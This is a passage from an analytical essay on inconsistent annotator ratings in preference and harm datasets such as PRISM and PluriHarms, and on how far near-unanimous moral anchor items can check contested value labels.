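Ghafouri and colleagues warned that some preference labels do not record real preferences, and they tested this claim on two datasets. In PRISM, 1,500 people rated chatbots' responses. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated. They used a language model to represent each prompt as a list of numbers and measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. They called a person's ratings of similar prompts inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences in both datasets.

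| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum similarity | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of ratings by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Inconsistency rate of the median annotator | 56% | 37% |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. The median annotator's rate can be much higher than the overall rate if a few very consistent people supplied many of the pairs. But the reported average difference across all 683 pairs is 23.7 points. If four-fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by at least 59 on average, whereas the cases Ghafouri and colleagues examined closely differed by 35. The 20% figure may therefore be unreliable.

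The closer examination covered 44 cases in which a person had rated the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes like this one. They attributed another 14 to preferences made up on the spot, such as when someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. Of the remaining five, four appeared to be misunderstandings of the task and one was a real but unsettled opinion.

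These numbers are small, and the classification is a matter of interpretation, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. They also selected only cases with a large difference, so the 25 non-attitudes do not mean that 57% of all ratings are meaningless. Only four of the 44 cases involved moral or political content, and none of those four was a non-attitude. Most of the other 40 cases were greetings, thanks, and factual questions.

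The score for a greeting might also depend on which other greetings the person had just seen. PRISM is therefore good evidence that individual ratings can be unstable, but it provides very little evidence about how stable moral judgements are.

### Inconsistent ratings of harm

PluriHarms is more relevant, because every rating is a judgement of harm. The 673 pairs of ratings come from 100 annotators and only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of the prompt pairs asked for the same thing in different words and should get similar ratings. In each of the other four, they thought one prompt was more harmful. The last column shows how many annotators clearly departed from these expectations, either by rating equivalent prompts more than 30 points apart or by rating the supposedly less harmful prompt as more harmful by over 15 points.

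| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | Expected result | Clear departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | Equal | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | Equal | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | Equal | 24% |
| Gaining children's trust online: under 12, or 14 to 16 | 85.9 and 79.5 | First more harmful | 3% |
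| Pupils' records: grades, or personal details | 28.4 and 51.1 | Second more harmful | 7% |
| Children tormenting a cat: milder, or more graphic | 68.2 and 74.2 | Second more harmful | 10% |
| Objects used for self-injury: with a safety reason, or without | 63.1 and 68.4 | Second more harmful | 11% |

The overall inconsistency rate of 36% is too high, because it counts sensible distinctions as inconsistencies. In the four pairs where one prompt was supposed to be worse, about 106 ratings differed by more than 15 points in the expected direction. These make up 44% of the 240 supposed inconsistencies. Someone who rated the request for pupils' personal details 20 points above the one about grades was doing what Ghafouri and colleagues thought a careful person should do. (The paper defines its categories differently in the main text and the appendix. This calculation uses the appendix, whose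 definitions fit the average ratings.)

Their narrower count, which includes only clear departures, is more useful. It covers 78 of the 673 cases (11.6%), of which 47 were large differences on equivalent prompts and 31 were in the wrong direction. Those 31 are 7.9% of the ratings of non-equivalent pairs. In one, an annotator gave the milder prompt about the cat 100 and the more graphic one 6.

Some departures may still be reasonable. On average, people rated the first reactor prompt 15 points higher than the second. Random inconsistency would have left the averages about equal, so annotators probably saw a difference. The first prompt mentions "ignoring alarms", while the second asks how to maximise power output and may sound more like engineering to a layperson. That explains a modest gap, but hardly the ratings of 100 and 0 that one annotator gave. With self-injury, an annotator might distrust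 a user who volunteers a safety reason and therefore rate that prompt as more harmful.

The three equivalent pairs illustrate why results on clear items do not carry over to harder ones. Only 5% of annotators gave very different ratings to the two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs, but 22% did so for the questions about the app, which had average ratings near the middle of the scale. Largely the same people rated both pairs, and the measure was the same. Testing them only on Goldman Sachs would have underestimated their inconsistency on the app by a factor of more than four.

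People rated each item separately. If they had seen the two prompts about the cat side by side, fewer would presumably have called the milder one worse. Preference data consist of side-by-side comparisons, so the 7.9% is not a suitable error rate for them.

### Who remains after filtering

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistency, because it persists among annotators who pass attention checks and answer consistently on unambiguous items. They give no figures for this, but the design of PluriHarms supports at least the part about attention checks. Its data exclude everyone who failed any of three checks on whether they could read and follow an instruction, so the people who gave the reactor prompts very different scores had passed all three.

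If passing such checks isn't enough, a manager might also remove the least consistent annotators, but this would probably raise the average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms annotators at the median level of inconsistency and found that the more consistent half rated prompts as 13.19 points more harmful on average. The correlation between a person's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65, which is strong for data of this kind.

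Removing the less consistent half of participants would raise the average by about 6.6 points. The paper's abstract gives the shift as over 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves, and the average for everyone lies midway between them. The smaller shift would still be enough to move many borderline prompts from acceptable to harmful.

There are at least three possible explanations for the gap, and they have different consequences for the manager:

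- People who see more harm may hold firmer views. Removing the others would then replace a mixed group's values with those of its stricter members.
- Careless answers may drift towards the middle of the scale. This would lower the ratings of very harmful prompts, and removing careless people would correct them.
- The measure may favour strict annotators. Someone who rates every dangerous prompt at 100 has no room to be inconsistent, however little thought he gives to each one.

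Ratings of harmless prompts would help distinguish the first two explanations. Careless answers should raise those ratings and lower the ratings of dangerous prompts, whereas stricter values should raise both. An average over all prompts cannot show which pattern occurred. To address the third explanation, researchers could measure consistency on one set of prompts and compare harm ratings on another, with both sets spread over the whole scale.

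Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They consider this especially important when only a few people label each item, as is usual in preference data. But small panels often disagree even without filtering. If 60% of people think a prompt is harmful, two random panels of five will reach opposite majority verdicts 43% of the time. To isolate the effect of filtering by consistency, one would have to remove the same number of annotators at random and subtract the resulting reversals.

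Demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency, although with about 100 annotators, small effects could have gone undetected. The remaining group could therefore have the same mix of ages and political views as before and still give noticeably higher harm ratings, and a manager monitoring who is left would not notice the change.

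This is evidence about filtering by consistency. Nobody has shown that moral anchor items have the same effect, though they might if they used the same scale. The graphic prompt about the cat had an average rating of 74.2. If a project required annotators to rate it at 80 or more, many people who condemn cruelty to cats would probably fail, perhaps because they doubt that a written story does much harm. Asking annotators to choose between two opposite verdicts is safer because the answer doesn't depend on how severely they use a scale.

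### How common near-unanimous items are

The datasets with the clearest moral items were written to contain such items, so they can't show how common those items are, but they do show what share of drafts passed screening. MoralChoice kept 60% of GPT-4's drafts, though some of the rejected drafts were duplicates, and Liga and colleagues kept 90% of the moral pairs they showed to annotators. Neither project required close to 99% agreement from a large panel, so a stricter test would leave fewer items.

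Ordinary preference datasets mostly lack the multiple judgments per item needed to tell clear items from contested ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, PRISM and HH, a widely used dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, have only one annotator per prompt.

PluriHarms has enough annotators, and the average ratings for the 14 prompts in the table let us calculate the minimum share of people who agreed on each. Suppose a rating of 50 or more counts as calling a prompt harmful. The two Goldman Sachs prompts averaged 6.2. If 12.4% of people gave 50 and everyone else gave 0, the average would be 6.2, so at most 12.4% called these prompts harmful and at least 87% called them harmless. By the same reasoning, at least 71% called the prompt about gaining the trust of children under 12 harmful. Actual agreement was probably higher, but only an average below 2.5 or above 97.5 would guarantee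 95% agreement, and none of the 14 prompts has an average in those ranges.

Near-unanimous items may be more common than these datasets suggest. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these prompts because they resembled each other, and PluriHarms deliberately covers the full range of opinion about harm. Its annotators also rated how harmful an answer to a prompt would be, and people can disagree about that even when they agree that the act itself is wrong. For example, someone can be certain that grooming children is wrong and still doubt that a chatbot's answer would make it more likely.

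Two other datasets would allow a direct count. DICES, released in 2023, has several people's safety judgements of each conversation, but it does not cover preferences in general. Community Alignment does, and it has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each. Researchers could count the prompts for which at least nine in ten annotators chose the same response out of four. They would then have to read those prompts and the explanations, since annotators may all prefer a response only because it is better written.

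## How far anchor items reach into contested questions

People agree on near-unanimous items because the wording removes every good reason to disagree. This limits what the items can show about a dataset's other labels, no matter how many such items it contains.

### What "just for fun" removes

In the claims about wrongness on Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's list, the agent has only a poor or trivial reason to act, so there is almost nothing to weigh against the harm. In a contested case, there is more to weigh against it. The comedian wants a laugh, like the user who locks up the apprentice, but his audience chose to come, and many people value the freedom to mock. People disagree about his joke because they weigh these things differently against the hurt.

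A crude model makes this more exact. An act does harm h and good g, and a person condemns it if

w × h > g

where w is how heavily that person weighs harm against good. Give the storeroom prank a harm of 10 and a good of 0.1, and give the joke a harm of 3 and a good of 3. Anyone with a w above 0.01 will condemn the prank, but only people with a w above 1 will condemn the joke. Two annotators with weights of 0.5 and 2 therefore agree about the apprentice and disagree about the comedian. Their answers to the anchor item show only that both weights are above 0.01.

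Besides weighing moral considerations differently, people can disagree about the facts and about whom morality protects. These further disagreements give them more reasons to differ about the joke, but hardly any to differ about the prank.

Researchers who study how circumstances affect moral judgement avoid easy items for this reason. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) draws on the high-ambiguity scenarios in MoralChoice rather than the low-ambiguity ones, where people's judgements are typically clear.

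### The coverage bound

Coverage, s, is the share of a dataset's value labels that anchor items can check. If e is the error rate among those labels and u is the error rate among the rest, the error rate for all the value labels is

E = s × e + (1 − s) × u

Anchor items can be used to estimate e, the error rate on the labels they cover, but not u, the error rate on the remaining labels, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If anchor items cover a share s of the labels, the overall error rate E lies between s × e and s × e + (1 − s). With 5% coverage and a 1% error rate on the covered labels, the overall error rate is between 0.05% and 95.05%.

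Nobody expects the true figure to be near 95%. If we assume annotators do at least as well as a coin toss on the uncovered labels, the upper limit falls to about 48%. That assumption is reasonable for many datasets, but the support for it comes from outside the anchor items.

Adding another thousand test stories about cruelty would make the estimate of e more precise but would not help much otherwise. The distance between the two limits is always 1 − s, and coverage rises only if the new items resemble labels that were previously uncovered. In a factual dataset, an auditor could draw 400 labels at random, look up the answers and estimate the error rate to within about 5 percentage points. An auditor of value labels can't do this with a random sample because there is nowhere to look up the answers.

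Some labels may be neither right nor wrong, since Cuneo and Shafer-Landau allow that a moral system may leave some questions without a determinate answer. If only half of the value labels have a correct answer, including the covered 5%, then between 0.05% and 45.05% of all value labels are wrong, or between 0.1% and 90.1% of those that could be wrong. Choosing between these figures and the earlier ones requires knowing how many moral questions have an answer, and philosophers disagree about that too.

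### Deducing verdicts from a fixed point

One way to raise coverage is to combine fixed points with ordinary facts and derive answers to further questions. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau discuss the objection that their examples are an unconnected heap of duties and so give no guidance on other cases. They reply that one or more general principles may unify the fixed points, but that finding out whether they do would take much more moral theorising. Nobody can yet use such a principle to label a dataset.

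The fixed points do not imply much about contested cases. Suppose a state is deciding whether to pay for cooling in its prisons, which get dangerously hot in summer. The claim that it is wrong to make people suffer merely for pleasure would count against leaving the cells hot if pleasure were the only purpose. But opponents of cooling cite cost, deterrence and what offenders deserve, so they can accept the claim without changing their minds.

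Facts sometimes rule out every purpose for an act except cruelty. A prison governor might stop inmates from receiving their children's letters, supposedly to prevent smuggling. Then an inspector discovers that staff already scan every letter, that they have never found anything, and that the governor has been sending friends jokes about the inmates crying. If the prompt includes these findings, a question that annotators might have disputed becomes an anchor item.

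Few disputed policies are so simple. Good evidence that hot cells do not deter crime would remove one argument against cooling them, but people could still object to the cost or disagree about how much an offender deserves to suffer, which no study of prisons can establish.

Deduction can still rule out a bad argument without settling the question. If a response defends the comedian by claiming that any laugh justifies any hurt, people can agree that this defence fails whether they would keep the joke or drop it.

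### Order items within a contested topic

An order item uses that kind of agreement. Both responses take the same side of a contested question, and one adds something nearly everyone rejects. In this invented example, both versions use the same prompt: "My state's prisons reach 40°C in summer. Should it pay to cool them?"

| | Both responses oppose cooling | Both responses support cooling |
|---|---|---|
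| Response 1 | No. Schools need the money more. I love the thought of children learning in new classrooms. | Yes. Heat like that can kill. I love the thought of everyone finally getting some sleep. |
| Response 2 | No. Schools need the money more. I love the thought of inmates gasping in their cells all night. | Yes. Heat like that can kill. Still, I love the thought of inmates gasping in their cells all night. |
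| Fixed answer | Response 1 | Response 1 |

All four responses contain a personal remark of similar length, so annotators cannot find the expected answer by rejecting chatty responses. Using both versions also helps identify people who label by political side. Someone who rewards whatever sounds harshest towards inmates will choose Response 2 both times, while a careful annotator can choose Response 1 both times, whatever he thinks of the spending.

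The fixed answer depends on a moral claim about a feeling, whereas Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's claims about wrongness concern acts. *Pleasure From Another's Pain* provides some evidence that people accept a moral claim about a feeling. It reports that people judge someone who takes pleasure in serious harm to another person to be both immoral and evil, even if he only observed the harm. The experiments separated this effect from that of malevolent desires, so people condemn the pleasure and not just a wish for the harm.

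Convicted prisoners are a harder case, because the survey in the essay on fanaticism found that a substantial minority of respondents want evil people to suffer. Item writers could avoid part of this problem by specifying that the inmates are awaiting trial for shoplifting, but they would still have to test the item on a large panel.

A correct answer suggests that the annotator read both responses to the end and did not reward cruelty on a subject that makes people angry. A wrong label in an existing dataset is a good reason to look for a misclick or a swapped response. But the item does not test the main question, because annotators never have to compare a "yes" to cooling with a "no". Supporters and opponents can pass equally well. The item does not check the shared argument either. If schools do not in fact need the money more, both responses in the first version contain the same mistake,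 so it does not affect which one is better.

Health researchers have long used a similar check. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between options, such as treatments, that differ in features like cost and effectiveness. Some experiments include a dominance test, in which one option is better on at least one feature and no worse on the others. People should choose the better option however they weigh the features. *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* (Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 112 such experiments from 2015 and found dominance tests in 28 of them. In the studies that supplied results, the share of people who chose the worse option ranged from 0% to 21%.

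Only one study had a failure rate above 10%, and neither option in that study was actually dominant, so researchers can misjudge which option everyone ought to prefer. People may also assume things the question doesn't state, such as that a more expensive treatment comes with better care. Similarly, an annotator could prefer Response 2 because he thinks someone who admits to an ugly feeling is more honest.

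Some people will fail even a sound dominance test. Tervonen and colleagues calculated how many failures to expect, using the same kind of formula that reward models use. Under this formula, about 2% of choices go to the worse option even when the better one leads by 4 points. Of the 14 tests they analysed this way, seven had fewer failures than expected, five had about the expected number and two had more. A 2% failure rate on an order item is therefore little reason to think that the annotators who failed it enjoy inmates' suffering.

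### Trusting annotators who pass

Managers can also assume that annotators who do well on anchor items do well on everything else. The coverage formula shows how much depends on this. If the error rate on uncovered labels is at most k times the rate on covered ones, the upper limit becomes

s × e + (1 − s) × k × e

In the earlier example, with coverage of 5% and an error rate of 1%, the upper limit is 1% if k is 1, about 9.6% if k is 10, and 95.05% again if k is 100. k cannot be estimated from anchor items, so a manager who quotes one of the lower figures is relying mostly on an assumption about k.

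Attention probably carries over from easy questions to contested ones better than judgement does, but being attentive or consistent on an easy question doesn't guarantee the same on others. In *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, an Australian study with 161 responses, 91% passed an easy test in which one option was plainly better, but only 77% gave the same answer when a question was repeated. Even if everyone who failed the easy test also changed their answer, at least 15% of those who passed it must have changed theirs. Some may have done so because they found the two options almost equally good, not because they were careless. But some annotators of *PluriHarms* gave equivalent prompts very different ratings, even though all of them had passed their attention checks.

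Someone who fails an easy item may still answer other questions thoughtfully. In *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?*, eight of 274 people chose an option that was worse than the alternative. One of them chose the more expensive option and said it cost less, an obvious slip. The same person explained almost all of their other choices and refused to make one, saying that young children and young adults matter equally. Excluding this person would have discarded a considered moral answer because of a mistake about a price.

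In *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, Jonker, Roudijk and Maas tested the two most common checks, dominance tests and repeated questions, in four new data collections and concluded that they are "unreliable screening tests". How well these checks work depends on the kind of bad answering they are supposed to catch, the number of options and the number of checks. In all but one scenario, a statistic called root likelihood did considerably better. It measures how probable a person's choices are, given the preferences a model attributes to them, so it needs no known answers.

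This might work on contested moral questions. If someone usually defends jokes about religion, the measure would pick up a string of choices that do not fit that pattern. However, it needs many comparisons that vary the same few features, and ordinary preference datasets seldom have them. It also favours people who follow a simple rule, so an annotator who always picks the response hardest on criminals, without reading the rest, would get an excellent score.

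There is also no agreed point at which to stop trusting a respondent. *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics* notes that health researchers have no standard for how many failed tests make a person's data unacceptable. They have used these tests for much longer than anyone has considered moral anchor items.

### A series from clear to contested

The makers of a dataset can measure how far agreement extends beyond the anchor items. They start with a clear case and add back the reasons it leaves out, one at a time. The figures in this example are invented.

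| Step | The user's reason for locking the apprentice in the dark | Panel members who call it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | His panic makes me laugh. | 99 of 100 |
| 2 | It makes me laugh, and all of us went through it when we started. | 93 of 100 |
| 3 | He will have to work in dark tunnels, and I want him to get used to it. I didn't ask him. | 71 of 100 |
| 4 | The same, but I told him beforehand and he didn't object. | 38 of 100 |
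| 5 | The same, but he asked me to do it. | 4 of 100 |

Agreement weakens as soon as the user mentions a tradition, and it is gone by the third step. At the second step, 93 of 100 people agreed, so the true share in the population could be from about 86% to 97%, and the makers would need a larger panel before using that step as an anchor item. If this work raised coverage from 5% to 8%, the upper limit on the overall error rate would fall from 95.05% to 92.08%.

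The series shows where people stop agreeing, which may not be where the user stops doing wrong. The 29 people who excuse him at the third step may be right, so an intermediate item can't become a gold item just because most of the panel chose one answer.

A series does provide one check on contested items. People may draw the line at any step, but someone who excuses the user at step 3 and condemns him at step 4 has answered out of order. Five yes-or-no answers can form 32 patterns, and only six of them never switch from "not wrong" back to "wrong". Someone guessing at random would produce one of those six 19% of the time, but with ten steps would produce an orderly pattern only about 1% of the time.

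The test makers should scatter the steps among other items, since anyone could order them if they appeared together. A single reversal near where a person draws the line may only reflect honest uncertainty. The makers must also establish that everyone agrees on the direction of each step, because some people may think that a tradition of locking up apprentices makes the act worse.

Several projects suggest that writing such series is feasible. For *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), three people graded the moral intensity of 229 acts. Their median grade matched the original for 207 acts and differed by more than one grade for only one act. When all three agreed, their grade matched the original for 187 of 191 acts, but when they disagreed, the median matched for only 20 of 38. Writers can therefore place clear cases on a scale quite reliably, but they need a panel to place disputed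 ones.

*PluriHarms* started with 5,692 prompts, and a language model wrote 11 versions of each, ranging from harmless to unmistakably harmful. People's ratings rose with the intended level of harm (a rank correlation of 0.59), and disagreement was greatest from the middle of the scale to fairly near the top. The final 150 prompts include at most two versions of any original, so they show that agreement tends to weaken at those levels across many subjects, but not where it breaks down on any one subject.

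The scenarios in *Morality is Contextual* are closer to a series. The paper has two sets of ten scenarios for each of three rules (against killing, breaking the law and deceiving), meant to produce a range of judgements.

### What to do with the remaining labels

None of these methods can settle whether the comedian should tell his joke or the state should cool its prisons, but a dataset still needs some entry for such items.

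#### Keeping the distribution of views

Dataset builders could record how many annotators chose each response without judging which response is right. If 60% of annotators would keep a joke, reporting that figure is accurate whether or not the joke is wrong. A single majority label would leave out the other 40%.

Developers can train models on this kind of information. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) sort labels into groups that reflect different values, using people's written reasons, an established list of values, or characteristics such as age and ethnicity. They then train a model to make calibrated predictions for each group. When a calibrated model gives a 70% chance that members of a group will object, about 70% of them do. For preference data, Parappan and Henao divide the difference between two reward scores by a number that depends on the group, then convert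 the result into a probability. A 2-point lead ordinarily gives an 88% chance of preference, but it gives a 73% chance for a group whose number is 2. The scores can also differ between groups. The paper reports that this method predicts better than existing methods and better preserves minority views.

Calibration makes a model accurate about what people choose, even when they choose badly, so developers would still have to set the answers to anchor items themselves, as they would with NUTMEG. They would also have to decide what the model says to a comedian who asks for advice, since a distribution of people's choices doesn't determine which answer to give.

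The recorded distribution of responses may not match the distribution of people's views. If half of the annotators have no opinion and guess, and the other half split 70 to 30, the recorded split will be 60 to 40. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore want developers to find out what the responses mean before deciding how to represent them. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, rewrite questions that people interpret differently, and use methods that preserve diversity only for genuine preferences. They accept that someone who chooses the same response in only 75% of contexts may still have a weak preference worth training on.

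Grouping people by background may also miss much of the disagreement. In *PluriHarms*, annotators' demographic and psychological traits alone explained about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. Most of the variation was between prompts, so traits could not have explained a large share. Still, people's written reasons are probably a better guide to their values than their age or income.

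#### Deciding by argument or procedure

An even split does not show that both sides have an equally good case. Some people may have a fact wrong or rely on an argument that would also justify returning a runaway slave. A panel that has to give reasons can find such mistakes, which a vote count would leave in place. If the arguments don't settle the question, a fair procedure, such as a vote by a panel drawn from the people the model will affect, can still decide what the model should do. The strongest argument for adjudication is that a developer has to make some decision anyway, and one made this way would be open to inspection.

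People who change their minds in a discussion may be responding to how many people hold each view rather than to arguments. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave 2,159 people two everyday dilemmas each, from a set of 135 that Reddit users had judged. Participants gave a verdict and said how confident they were. Some then saw what share of Reddit users agreed and disagreed with them, without any arguments, and everyone answered again. Participants who saw the shares changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9% of judgements, compared with 5.3% for those who saw nothing about other people's views.

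Seeing the shares also made some people more confident in their verdicts, although it taught them nothing new about the dilemmas themselves. In cases where confidence could still rise, it rose without a change of verdict 25.9% of the time, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

A panel should record private verdicts first and exchange arguments before anyone learns the tally. A comparison group that sees only the tally would show how much of the change in verdicts comes from conformity. Even after exchanging arguments, Gert's account implies, informed and impartial people will sometimes rank the harms differently. A vote can settle what the developer will do in those cases, but the result should not become a gold item, because an annotator who disagrees with the panel has not made a mistake.

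#### Settling for a check on gross errors

Some labeling errors don't depend on an item's content. If software randomly swaps the two responses in 3% of comparisons, about 3% of the labels on both anchor and contested items will be wrong for that reason. The makers can estimate this rate from the anchor items without knowing whether the comedian should tell his joke, because the error is that the dataset records the opposite of what the annotator chose. The coverage bound doesn't apply to such errors, since they are equally common across all items. The strongest argument for accepting a modest check is that it finds faults the makers can repair, without requiring them to treat disagreement about values as a fault.

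Some evidence also suggests that stricter screening would change little. Ten of the studies that Tervonen and colleagues reviewed tested the effect of excluding participants, and in all ten the model was not sensitive to it. Tervonen and colleagues recommend using dominance tests to assess a study's design and oppose using them as a simple rule for removing participants. However, their evidence comes from average preferences about health, and a few bad labels matter more when each item has only one label.

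Even with this modest use, there is a risk that other people will read too much into the score. If a developer announces that its annotators answered 99% of moral test questions correctly, readers may reasonably take this as a reason to trust the labels on prison policy, even though the score would be the same whether every annotator supported or opposed cooling the cells. The prison labels would then carry unearned authority, and their critics might appear to be disputing that cruelty is wrong.

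In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, when participants saw both how opinion divided and how certain each side was, their views tended to weaken less if their own side was more certain. The other side's certainty had no clear association with this weakening. A score of 99% might similarly reassure developers who already share the annotators' politics, though nobody has tested this.

Developers can reduce the risk by publishing the coverage next to the score and describing the other labels separately. They could write, "Annotators gave the expected answer to 99% of anchor items, which resemble about 5% of our value labels. For the other 95%, we recorded what each annotator chose and did not determine who was right."
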